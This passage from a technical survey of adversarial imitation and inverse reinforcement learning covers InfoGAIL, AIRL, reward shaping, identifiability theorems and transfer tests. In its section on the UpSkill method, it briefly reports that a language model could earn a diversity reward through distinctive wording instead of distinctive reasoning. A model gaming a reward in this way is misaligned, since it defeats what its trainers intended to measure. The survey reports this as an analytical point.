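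Adding a second code doesn't remove this freedom. Suppose u is the gait (trot or canter) and v is the speed (slow or fast), each set by an independent fair coin flip. Let w record whether they match, where trot matches slow and canter matches fast. Then u and w are also independent fair coin flips, and they determine the behaviour as fully as u and v do. But w has no simple name, because switching it from "match" to "differ" speeds up a trot and slows down a canter.

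Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no unsupervised method can be relied on to recover the separate factors behind a dataset without assumptions about both the model and the data. In their experiments, the methods achieved the statistical properties that their training objectives encouraged, but labels still seemed necessary to tell which trained models had separated the factors well. Similarly, a high score on InfoGAIL's information term shows that the codes differ, but not that they differ in a way anyone would recognise.

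InfoGAIL therefore has to assume that the number and proportions of the codes are fixed, that each run has a single code, and that the divisions people would name are easier for the network to learn than the alternatives. The last assumption was reasonable for overtaking, where passing on the left or the right is probably the most visible difference in the recordings. It is much less certain for a dataset that mixes gaits, speeds and individual animals.

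*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* independently reached InfoGAIL's objective in the same year. Its derivation starts by rewarding a policy whose actions in a given state are hard to predict without the code and easy to predict with it, which amounts to maximising the mutual information between code and action. On a simulated walker, the recordings mixed running forwards, running backwards and jumping, and a policy given a three-valued code learned all three. Plain GAIL jumped whatever the code was. When an arm had to reach four targets, the policy reached all of them with a four-valued code, but only two with a continuous code, which doesn't require the user to choose the number of values.

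The most revealing test had a single target, which the expert always reached in the same way. The researchers gave the policy a code with two values and thinned out the recordings to give it more freedom, and it learned two different routes to the target. They present this as a way to discover alternative solutions, which may be useful for a robot. But at most one of the routes was the expert's, so a code that is easy to name may not describe how the expert behaves.

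### Taking the code from the expert's own run

InfoGAIL trains its code-predicting network Q only on the learner's behaviour, so the codes can fail to match any real division among the experts. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) instead learns the code from the demonstrations, using a variational autoencoder. An encoder network compresses a whole demonstration into a short vector z, and a policy network is trained to reproduce the demonstrator's actions from z and the current state. A penalty keeps the distribution of vectors close to a standard bell curve, so that nearby vectors tend to produce similar behaviour.

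That first stage is a form of behavioural cloning. In the adversarial stage that follows, each round has four steps:

1. Pick a demonstration and encode it as z.
2. Run the policy with that z.
3. Train a discriminator, which also receives z, to tell the policy's state-action pairs from those of the chosen demonstration.
4. Use TRPO to make the policy harder to tell apart.

The policy in this stage adds a learned correction to the cloned policy, which stays fixed.

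Giving z to the discriminator lets it detect the crossed policy from the two-choice world. If the encoder gives the experts' AX and BY runs different vectors, the discriminator learns that only A and X go with the first vector. It can then distinguish a learner that does A then Y under that vector from an expert. Because the encoder reads whole runs, z can link early and late choices, which single state-action pairs cannot do.

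Wang and colleagues trained a simulated walker on 1,200 demonstrations from 60 policies, which moved at different speeds and had odd individual gaits. GAIL blended the behaviours. The cloned policy imitated some of them but did poorly overall, and adversarial training then brought its speed much closer to each demonstrator's. On a humanoid with six styles of movement, cloning worked surprisingly well, but the humanoid fell too often to be useful. Adversarial training made it more stable. For a reaching arm with 1,500 demonstrations, cloning alone was enough.

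The vectors have 20 numbers for the walker and 30 for the humanoid, and nobody could name what each number does. A user can still control the policy by supplying a new recording, which the encoder turns into a vector so that the policy can imitate its style. Plotting the walker's vectors also revealed clusters by speed, although no label recorded speed. For the arm, averaging the vectors of two movements produced a movement that ended between their targets. These vectors are harder to interpret than a short list of styles, but they are tied more closely to the demonstrations.

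### Codes that change during a run

A single code per run suits a driver with a fixed habit, but not a recording in which the driver follows a lane, changes lanes and then turns. Sharma and colleagues designed Directed-Info GAIL for recordings like this. Its code c_t stands for the sub-task at step t.

Mutual information causes trouble here, because an estimator of c_t would read the whole run, including steps that have not happened yet. A policy in use has to choose its next code without knowing the future. Sharma and colleagues replace mutual information with directed information,

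I(τ → c) = H(c) − Σ_t H(c_t | c_1, …, c_{t−1}, τ_1, …, τ_t),

in which each term uses only earlier codes and the run so far. They first train a variational autoencoder on the expert recordings, with an encoder that infers each code from the current state and the previous code. They then fix the encoder's weights and use it during adversarial training, both to draw realistic sequences of codes and to judge whether the policy's behaviour fits them.

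| Task | GAIL | Autoencoder alone | Directed-Info GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 219 | 1,000 |
| Hopper | 3,623 | 499 | 3,662 |
| Walker | 4,858 | 1,550 | 5,084 |

Dividing the task into segments did not reduce performance. The scores don't show whether the segments are sensible, since a policy could score as well with arbitrary ones.

Reinforcement learning researchers have long called this sort of sub-task policy an option. Option-GAIL gives the discriminator the current and previous options along with the state and action. An occupancy measure that includes the options determines the whole hierarchical policy, just as the ordinary measure determines an ordinary policy. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2022) adds a directed-information term to Option-GAIL's objective. However, the expert recordings don't include the options,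 so the learner has to infer them and can again divide the behaviour in the wrong place.

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) extends the idea to teams. In its example, workers share the tasks at two conveyor belts, but each sees only the immediate surroundings, so two may turn up at the same belt while the other is unattended. A single policy for the whole team describes recordings of such behaviour badly. The paper's method, DTIL, gives each member one policy for choosing the next subtask and another for carrying it out, and treats the other members as part of the environment. It modelled team behaviour better than earlier multi-agent methods in a range of collaborative tasks. The user must supply the set of possible subtasks and can label a few recordings, so DTIL has help in dividing the behaviour into subtasks.

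### Buying meaning with labels

Labelling every recording is the direct way to fix what the codes mean. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) gives the discriminator a known behaviour label, and the later ACGAIL also learns from fully labelled data. The behaviours are therefore named before training starts, and the learner is trained to produce the behaviour that matches each label.

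Labels alone do not determine which behaviour suits a situation. *Triple-GAIL* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds a selector network that chooses the skill, and trains it together with the policy and the discriminator. The selector learns from the policy's runs as well as the experts'. On recordings of real drivers and of a real-time strategy game, Triple-GAIL reproduced the demonstrators' mixture of behaviours better than earlier methods. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis identify the automatic choice of skill as its main advance over InfoGAIL.

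Labelling hours of movement by hand is tedious, and some styles of movement are much rarer than others. *Ess-InfoGAIL*, published in 2023, needs only a few labels, which it uses to train the code-predicting network to match each code to a style. The network also trains on unlabelled expert data, where the objective rewards confident predictions whose overall proportions match an estimate of how common each style is. Training adjusts that estimate, and the policy draws its codes in the learned proportions, so it can separate the styles without distorting how common they are. In a test with four paths, two of them rare in the recordings, Ess-InfoGAIL learned a separate code for each.

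In *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this approach on motion recordings of real dogs, with labels for less than 5% of the data. One code selects a walk, pace, trot, canter or jump, and a continuous input varies the style within it. InfoGAIL tended to give slow and fast trots separate codes, so the ambiguity in the dog example also arises in practice. The new method also beat ACGAIL, but most of ACGAIL's labels came from a classifier that struggled with transitions between gaits, and ACGAIL might have done better if all the data had been labelled by hand.

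Another controller could use the robot's codes, which is stronger evidence that they are meaningful. Fu and colleagues trained a second policy to choose among trot, canter and jump using depth images. It took a real robot round an agility course with six kinds of obstacle in 26 seconds, and its success rate on the full course was above 78%. Human operators using the same codes could not switch between them quickly enough to finish reliably.

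Even rough labels can help. In *Imitation Learning Based on Disentangled Representation Learning of Behavioral Characteristics*, Oishi, Sakaino and Tsuji (2025) asked the demonstrator to mark short stretches of movement as slow, moderate or fast, and as weak, moderate or strong. Each scale has its own latent variable, which is trained to predict the marks. A person could then tell a robot to wipe a whiteboard harder or faster while it was wiping. The method has no discriminator. Unlike InfoGAIL, where people interpret the latent variables after training, it lets the demonstrator decide their meaning beforehand and trains the behaviour to match.

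### Several styles without a discriminator

Behavioural cloning used to predict an average action, which steers the car into the tree when some experts pass it on the left and others on the right. Newer cloning methods can represent several choices, and they usually predict a short sequence of actions at once, which keeps those actions consistent. Some use a latent variable, as Wang and colleagues did in their first stage. Others are diffusion or flow policies, which gradually turn random noise into actions, so different noise can lead to different choices.

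In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) work out where each type fails. To reproduce K equally common choices reliably, a latent variable must carry at least log K nats of information about the expert's action. The usual training penalty limits that information to C/β, where β is the weight of the penalty and C doesn't depend on β, so the choices merge if β is too large. They expect this to happen at the default β of 10 in ACT, a widely used robot policy.

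Diffusion and flow policies turn continuously varying noise into actions, so between the noise that leads left around a tree and the noise that leads right, some noise leads into the tree. The network can shrink that region only by making its output change very steeply as the noise changes. In simulated navigation with two or four possible routes, a flow policy succeeded at least 99% of the time. With 16 routes, it covered all or nearly all of them but succeeded in fewer than half its attempts, because much of the noise produced paths between the valid ones. A policy that predicted the average path failed every time on all four tasks.

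Datres and colleagues also estimated that the recordings in five standard simulation benchmarks contain an average of 1.00 to 1.23 distinct choices per state, depending on the benchmark. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a policy can represent several styles. On a real robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, averaging the two failed completely, but a policy that had kept only one succeeded 85% of the time. This supports Ke and colleagues' view that one good way is often enough, at least when the aim is to finish the task.

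A diffusion policy has no codes that a user can set. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, add them by keeping the trained policy fixed and training a second, steering policy to choose the noise fed into it. The steering policy receives a code and is rewarded when another network can identify that code from the states the agent visits. This reward is InfoGAIL's information term. The fixed policy takes the place of InfoGAIL's discriminator, because the steering policy can act only through a network that has already learned to imitate the recordings.

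The substitution seems to stop the codes from creating distinctions that are absent from the recordings. Longhini and colleagues trained policies on recordings with one, two and four goals and gave the steering policy four codes each time. The estimated mutual information was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 nats, where perfect separation of the goals would give 0, 0.69 and 1.39. With one goal, the codes separated nothing, whereas the arm had produced a spurious second route to its single target. The goals were points on a plane, so the result may not hold for subtler differences in style.

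The codes also help to preserve variety when reinforcement learning later improves the policy, though much of it is still lost. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the original policy solved 20 of 24 routes reliably. After ordinary fine-tuning, the four methods tested kept between one and six on average. Adding the information reward to three of them raised the number to between seven and ten, with success rates of at least 94%.

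*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language models, without demonstrations. It puts a numbered strategy label before each maths question. The model earns one reward for correct answers and another for answers that are more probable under the given label than on average across labels. On school maths problems, the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct rose by about 3% for two models and fell for a third. The model can earn the second reward through distinctive wording rather than distinctive reasoning, so the labels need not correspond to real strategies.

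In InfoGAIL, the discriminator ties the codes to the experts' behaviour and also trains the policy, through practice, to stay near the states that experts visit. An encoder, a few labels or a fixed diffusion policy can now tie the codes to behaviour instead, so the case for adversarial training rests on keeping the policy near those states. Sharma and colleagues' autoencoder scored 499 on Hopper by itself, and adversarial training raised the score to 3,662. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022) likewise learns the styles by cloning and adds GAIL to make the policy robust in unfamiliar states.

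But those older clones predicted one action at a time, so their results may understate what cloning can do now. Practice doesn't require a discriminator either. Seo and Unhelkar matched occupancy with a non-adversarial method because it trains more stably, and Longhini and colleagues used a task reward. Adversarial training is no longer necessary for imitating several styles, but the robot dog shows that it is still a good option when a simulator is available and there are too few recordings for cloning alone.

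## Does GAIL recover what the expert wanted?

GAIL does not recover what the expert wanted. The discriminator supplies the reward during training, but once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair. Its reward is then constant, so a new policy trained on it elsewhere would not learn which route to take.

Saving a discriminator from earlier in training doesn't help, because its output depends on the learner as much as on the expert. If an expert in the two-route world goes left three times in four, GAIL's reward favours the left route when the learner splits its trips evenly and the right route when the learner goes left nine times in ten, even though the expert's preferences haven't changed.

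This seems to conflict with Ho and Ermon's derivation, in which the learned cost solves an IRL problem. The entropy bonus explains the difference. At the solution, the gap in cost between the two routes equals the bonus's weight λ times the log of the learner's odds of going left. With λ at 1, the learner goes left 63% of the time and the gap is 0.52, about half the expert's actual preference of log 3, or 1.1. A smaller λ brings the learner closer to the expert but shrinks the gap. At 0.01 the gap is about 0.01, probably too small for a discriminator trained on samples to measure. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one task, which leaves no gap. They focused on the policy, as *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out, and did not analyse the learned reward.

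### Putting the policy inside the discriminator

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how adversarial training can keep the reward. GAIL's discriminator learns to compare the expert's behaviour with the learner's, although the program can already compute how likely the learner was to choose each action. Finn and colleagues build those probabilities into the discriminator, so that it only has to learn about the expert. For a whole trajectory τ,

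D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = e^(−c(τ)) / Z.

Here q(τ) is the learner's probability of producing trajectory τ, c(τ) is the trajectory's total learned cost, and Z makes the values of p add up to one. D is now the probability that the trajectory came from the expert, the opposite of Ho and Ermon's convention.

The formula for p is the maximum entropy model again. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator still outputs 0.5 everywhere, but the cost inside it stays informative. The best cost doesn't depend on what the learner does, because p must equal the expert's distribution. The table shows this for the expert who goes left three times in four. Each entry is the reward for the left route minus the reward for the right.

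| Learner's probability of left | GAIL's reward, −log D | Structured discriminator's reward, −c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | −1.23 | 1.10 |

Finn and colleagues prove that training this discriminator together with a policy amounts to maximum entropy IRL. The main obstacle to that kind of IRL in large problems is Z, which is a sum over every possible trajectory. An existing algorithm, guided cost learning, estimates Z from samples. It trains a policy to produce low-cost trajectories, then weights each one to correct for how often the policy produces it. The proof has three parts:

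1. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the same estimate.
2. With that value of Z, the discriminator's gradient with respect to the cost is the gradient of maximum entropy IRL.
3. The policy's loss, log(1 − D) − log D, averages to its expected cost minus its entropy, plus a constant.

Finn and colleagues did not test the idea. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did, and found that a discriminator for whole trajectories overfitted and gave the policy a poor signal. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with 50 demonstrations, the method scored −671, while the expert scored 1,811. Their own method, AIRL, applies the same structure to single state-action pairs:

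D(s,a) = e^(f(s,a)) / (e^(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

The function f is a neural network, and the program fills in π(a|s) from the current policy. D is again the probability that the pair came from the expert. Dividing D by 1 − D gives e^f/π, so AIRL's reward for the policy is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

Summed over a run, the second term averages to the policy's entropy. The policy therefore maximises f plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere. That requires e^f to equal π_E, so

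f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

Until the learner matches the expert, the best f also includes the log of how much more often the expert visits the state than the learner does. This term disappears as the two converge, but in practice f never settles completely. Fu and colleagues warn that a reward taken from the end of training tends to fit the latest policy and can lose the information that guided earlier ones, making it hard to train a new policy from scratch. To reduce the problem, they keep samples from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data.

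AIRL learned an explicit reward and still imitated the expert about as well as GAIL did. It scored higher than GAIL on HalfCheetah (1,840 against 1,643) and lower on the four-legged Ant (1,239 against 1,359).

### One policy, many rewards

The f that AIRL finds is a valid reward in the sense that an agent maximising f plus the entropy bonus behaves exactly like the expert. But f is also the logarithm of the expert's policy, which behavioural cloning could have estimated without adversarial training. It therefore seems to contain no more information about the expert's aims than the policy does.

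As in the earlier discussion of starting GAIL from a clone, the maximum causal entropy model makes log π_E(a|s) the true reward plus the expected change in V, the total the expert expects from a state onwards. This quantity is called the expert's advantage, and with discounting it is

log π_E(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

This expression contains the true reward r, but also the expert's expectation about the next state, which depends on the dynamics of the training environment.

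Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already studied terms of this kind for a different purpose. Engineers often add hints to a reward to speed up learning, such as a small bonus for getting closer to the goal, and a badly chosen hint can change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues proved that a hint of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

never does so, whatever function Φ, called the potential, the engineer picks. They also proved that no other kind of added term is safe without further knowledge of the environment. The reason the potential is safe is that its contributions cancel. Arriving in a state adds its potential and leaving it subtracts the same amount at the same discount. If the potential is zero where the run ends, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

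This freedom is useful to an engineer but a problem for IRL, because a shaped reward explains the expert's behaviour as well as the true reward does. The advantage function is one such shaped reward, with the value function V as its potential.

In the two-route world, entering G pays 1 and nothing else pays. Let Φ(L) be 2 and every other potential be 0.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
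|---|---|---|
| S, left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| S, right | 0 | 0 |
| L, on | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| R, on | 1 | 1 |

Under the shaped reward, the left route is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9 and the right route is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Both values match those under the true reward, so recordings of an expert who takes each route half the time fit both rewards.

Now suppose a wall blocks the left road, so that going "left" leaves the agent at S. Under the true reward, the agent should go right and collect 0.9. The shaped reward still gives 1.8 for choosing "left" at S, and the agent can now repeat that choice forever, for a discounted total of 1.8/(1 − 0.9) = 18. A newly trained agent therefore pushes against the wall and never reaches G. In the original world, the penalty at L offset the 1.8, but the agent no longer reaches L.

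Ng and colleagues' proof still holds in the new world. Recalculating the shaping term there would give 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for pushing the wall. The failure comes from storing the reward as a fixed number for each state and action, because that number was correct only while "left" led to L.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to give the shaping a place of its own. They split f into two networks,

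f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the reward and h is meant to absorb the shaping. After training, they discard h and keep g. The important restriction is that g receives only the state. A function of the state can't pay 1.8 for going left at S and nothing for going right, so g cannot reproduce the shaped reward in the table.

If the true reward also depends only on the state and each action has one possible outcome, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as f, so g = r and h = V is a solution. Fu and colleagues prove that it is the only solution, apart from added constants, if the environment meets their decomposability condition, which requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

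The two-route world does not meet this condition, and the same failure can occur there even with a state-only reward. L and R are linked, because S leads to both, but nothing links them to S or G. Setting both Φ(L) and Φ(R) to 2 gives a reward of 1.8 at S and −1 at L and R. This reward depends only on the state and makes both routes worth 0.9. But once the wall goes up, the agent can collect 1.8 at every step by staying at S.

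Adding an action to every state that keeps the agent in place would link all the states. An agent that earned 1.8 at S would then prefer to stay there, even in the original world. Recordings of an expert who could have stayed there but moved on would be evidence against that reward.

Theorem 5.1 in Fu and colleagues' paper generalises this argument. It assumes a true reward that depends only on the state, linked states, and a learned state-only reward that produces the expert's policy in the training environment. The learned reward is then disentangled, meaning that it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics. To see why, suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by an amount b(s). Producing the same policy requires

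b(s) = γE[k(s′)] − k(s)

for some function k, whichever action the agent takes. The left side does not depend on the action, so every action available in s must lead to the same average value of k. Fu and colleagues conclude that k has the same value in all the states that s can lead to, and therefore in all linked states. If k is constant everywhere, so is b. (As before, a constant is harmless if the agent cannot change the length of the episode.)

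Theorem 5.2 is the converse, that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues use an example in which action a leads from S to A, action b leads from S to B, and the agent then returns to S. The reward is 1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. Without discounting, a second reward that gives 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b has the same best policy. If the two actions swap destinations, an agent with the second reward still chooses a and gets −1 under the first reward on every trip.

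In a test with 16 states, four actions and random dynamics, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, which was 1 for any action in one state. With a reward that could also depend on the action, it recovered the advantage instead. State-only rewards also did better in changed environments, although later researchers dispute how reliably AIRL's rewards transfer.

The theorems do not apply if the true reward depends on the action. A driver may care about fuel or the discomfort of hard braking, and g(s) can represent these only if the state records them. Restricting the reward to the state also lowered AIRL's imitation score on HalfCheetah from 1,840 to 892. One likely reason is that the benchmark's reward penalises effort, which depends on the action.

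### When is the reward identifiable?

A reward is identifiable in an environment if unlimited recordings of the expert acting there would determine it, usually up to a constant. How much the recordings reveal about the reward depends on the assumed model of the expert. If we assume only that the expert is optimal, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) therefore aims to recover the whole set of rewards that fit. Under the maximum causal entropy model, an agent with zero reward would act at random, so that reward is ruled out if the expert favours some actions over others.

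Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what remains open under the maximum causal entropy model. Every reward that fits a policy has the form

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

and any function v will do. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves one free number per state, v(s), which is the value the expert would have placed on the state. Setting v to zero gives log π_E, the reward AIRL finds without its restriction. An agent with that reward can behave like the expert while considering only the next step, because no state is worth more than another.

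Assuming that the reward depends only on the state removes much of this freedom, but not always all of it, even when the states are linked. Cao and colleagues give the example of a world where every state can lead to every other, but the agent has only one action. An observer learns nothing about the reward from watching the agent because it has no choices.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a different counterexample, with three states. From the middle state, the agent moves to each of the three with probability 1/3. Once it enters either of the other two, it can never leave. The middle state links all three, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the learned reward can still differ from the true one by more than a constant. Their replacement condition is that the rank of P − I must be one less than the number of states, where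 P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. In their example, the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

This condition is not enough either. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, so all the states are linked and P − I has the required rank. One state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but the expert cannot influence how often it gets there, so it acts at random. A constant reward explains that behaviour just as well.

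Both conditions look at where the agent goes, but the reward shows only in how the agent's choices change where it goes. The exact condition, which Cao and colleagues prove, compares actions with one another. A state-only reward is identifiable if the only functions v that satisfy

Σ_s′ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)] v(s′) = 0

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b are constants. In the world with uniformly random moves, the bracket is always zero, so every function satisfies the equation and the condition fails.

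Zhang and colleagues' example fits two cases. In the first, the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the reward is not identifiable. In the second, the agent has three actions, one for each destination, and chooses evenly among them. Its choices then show that it values the destinations equally, and the condition holds. The matrix P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

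When every action has only one possible outcome, the exact condition reduces to requiring that the states be linked. These objections therefore do not affect Fu and colleagues' proof that AIRL recovers the reward in deterministic environments, but their more general Theorem 5.1 needs the stronger condition.

The choice of training algorithm can also make the recovered reward depend on the dynamics again. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who maximises reward with no entropy bonus, and an AIRL learner trained with soft actor-critic, which adds one. They prove that the recovered reward then contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy in the training environment. More recordings of the expert would not remove this term, because it comes from a mismatch between the expert and the model of the expert.

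### Rewards that depend on the next state

A reward could also depend on where an action leads, so that the expert is rewarded for moving from S to L, say, instead of for being at S. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this larger class of rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They find that demonstrations leave two things undetermined, even if the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model exactly: the potential Φ, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states. The division is undetermined because only the average reward affects the expert's choice. If an action might lead to either of two states, raising the reward for one and lowering it for the other leaves the behaviour unchanged as long as the average stays the same.

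A learned reward can assign any value to a transition that never happens in the demonstrations. Before the wall goes up, going left never leaves the agent at S, so a reward could give that transition 0, 1.8 or a million and fit the recordings equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits unlimited demonstrations perfectly can give each action any average reward.

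AIRL avoids this by assuming that the reward depends only on the current state. The recordings cannot confirm that assumption, because rewards that depend on more than the current state fit them just as well. Judging whether the assumption is reasonable requires knowledge of the task.

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the new policy will run in the original environment. Skalse and colleagues show that all the rewards consistent with this kind of expert's behaviour have the same optimal policies there. But a reward is also less necessary in that case, since GAIL can already provide a policy.

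### Learning more from deadlines and new environments

Shaping terms cancel because no term for the final state remains at the end of the run. But if every run stops after exactly T steps, the total effect of shaping is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's final state. An expert with the shaped reward would then try to finish in states with a high potential, and its behaviour near the deadline would reveal the potential.

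Kim and colleagues use this to show that some rewards are fully identifiable. They assume the maximum causal entropy model, a fixed starting state, actions whose outcomes are certain, and a reward that does not change over time. The agent must also be able to get from any state-action pair to any other. If the runs are long enough, the recordings determine the reward for every state and action, up to a constant, if and only if the lengths of the possible loops have no common factor above 1. A single action that leaves the agent where it is meets this condition, because it creates a loop of length 1.

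Their practical example is a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from the paths they take through a maze with cheese and traps. They recommend a maze in which the mouse can choose to stay still. The same kind of action made the state-only reward recoverable in the two-route world, although here the reward may also depend on the action. The result requires the observer to know the deadline and see how behaviour changes as it approaches, which takes many complete runs.

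Recordings from more than one environment also provide evidence about the reward. Suppose an observer watches the expert before and after the wall blocks the left road. Once the wall is there, an expert who wants only to reach G goes right, while one with the shaped reward, which gives 1.8 for going left, would push against the wall. Seeing the expert go right therefore rules out the shaped reward.

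Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify a reward up to a constant, even if it depends on the action. The expert's reward must be the same in both, and the dynamics must differ sufficiently. Two discount factors can also be enough, because a patient expert and an impatient one weigh immediate and future rewards differently. Cao and colleagues want the exact reward partly because of a problem in economics. According to the Lucas critique, people's decision rules change when policy changes, so past behaviour is a poor guide to how they will respond, and predicting their response requires knowing what they are trying to achieve.

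The wall alone does not make the two environments different enough to identify the true reward. Let Φ(S) and Φ(L) both be 2, with all other potentials at 0. Going left at S then earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 whether the agent arrives at L or stays at S. The new reward differs from the true one but fits the expert's behaviour with and without the wall. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general test. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward, recordings from the two environments cannot identify the true one.

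A third environment could rule out the false reward. If "left" took the agent to R, both actions would be equally good for an expert who wants to reach G. But under the false reward, going left would be worth −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 and going right −2 + 0.9 = −1.1. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theory to larger groups of experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or discount rates.

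These results assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of recordings, the observer has to estimate it. Cao and colleagues note that the quality of the recovered reward then depends on how well the environments separate the possible values of v. If two environments are almost alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

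## When does a recovered reward work where a copied policy fails?

A recovered reward should be most useful when the environment changes after the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues tested this in two simulated tasks. In each, they recorded demonstrations in one environment and ran the test in an altered one.

In the first task, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it must go round a wall on the left. For the test, the wall moves so that only the route on the right is open. In the second task, a four-legged robot called the ant learns to run forwards, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs. The healthy ant travels sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face the way it is going and crawl on its hind legs, so the old gait no longer works.

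The IRL methods learned a reward in the original environment, and the researchers then used it to train a new policy in the altered one. GAIL has no lasting reward to reuse, so they transferred its trained policy unchanged. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| What moved to the new environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a whole-trajectory discriminator, states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
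| Reward from a whole-trajectory discriminator, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, training on AIRL's state-only reward worked almost as well as training on the true reward. On the ant, it reached only about 41% of the score achieved with the true reward, but no other method moved the ant forwards. With AIRL's state-action reward, the new policy tried the old path through the maze, like the agent in the two-route world that keeps pushing against the wall.

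AIRL and GAIL had imitated about equally well in the original environments, so the reward's advantage appeared only after the change. The state-only restriction halved AIRL's imitation score on HalfCheetah but reduced its score on the ant only from 1,239 to 1,089.

### An uneven comparison

The test of the recovered reward included a full round of new training in the altered maze, while GAIL's policy got none. The extra training alone doesn't explain the result, because AIRL's state-action reward still failed with the same training. But the table doesn't show how GAIL would have done with some training in the altered maze.

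*State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019) comes closer to an even test. Its learners practised in altered bodies while imitating recordings from the original ones. The three altered ants had a denser body, a lighter body, or front legs at three quarters of their normal length, and a swimming robot was altered in three similar ways. AIRL scored higher than GAIL on five of the six bodies, but both failed on the ants, scoring below zero every time. The task differs from Fu and colleagues' because AIRL had to learn its reward in the altered body. Still, the results suggest that practice in the new environment would not have been enough for GAIL to succeed, because its discriminator still rewards movements that the new body may be unable to make.

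A copied policy can also survive a mild change. *oIRL* (2020) trained a policy with AIRL on a normal ant, then transferred the policy, not the reward, to altered ants. With one leg shortened, the policy scored 134.3, compared with 335.4 for training on the true reward. With all the legs doubled in length, it scored −11.6, compared with 142.9. The paper also splits the policy into several options, each with its own reward, and using four options raised the shortened-leg score to 167.1. These scores measure how well a policy transfers without a reward, though people sometimes treat them as evidence about AIRL's reward.

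### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have reused the maze and the disabled ant, with mixed results. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) largely reproduced the original scores for state-only AIRL, with −8.87 in the maze and 111.71 on the ant. Its own method lets the weight on the entropy bonus differ between states. This raised the ant's score to 298.09, close to what Fu and colleagues got from the true reward. Adding the same weights to GAIL gave the best score in the maze, which casts doubt on the view that only a disentangled reward can cope with a moved wall. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also used a maze and a disabled ant, and its learned rewards transferred too.

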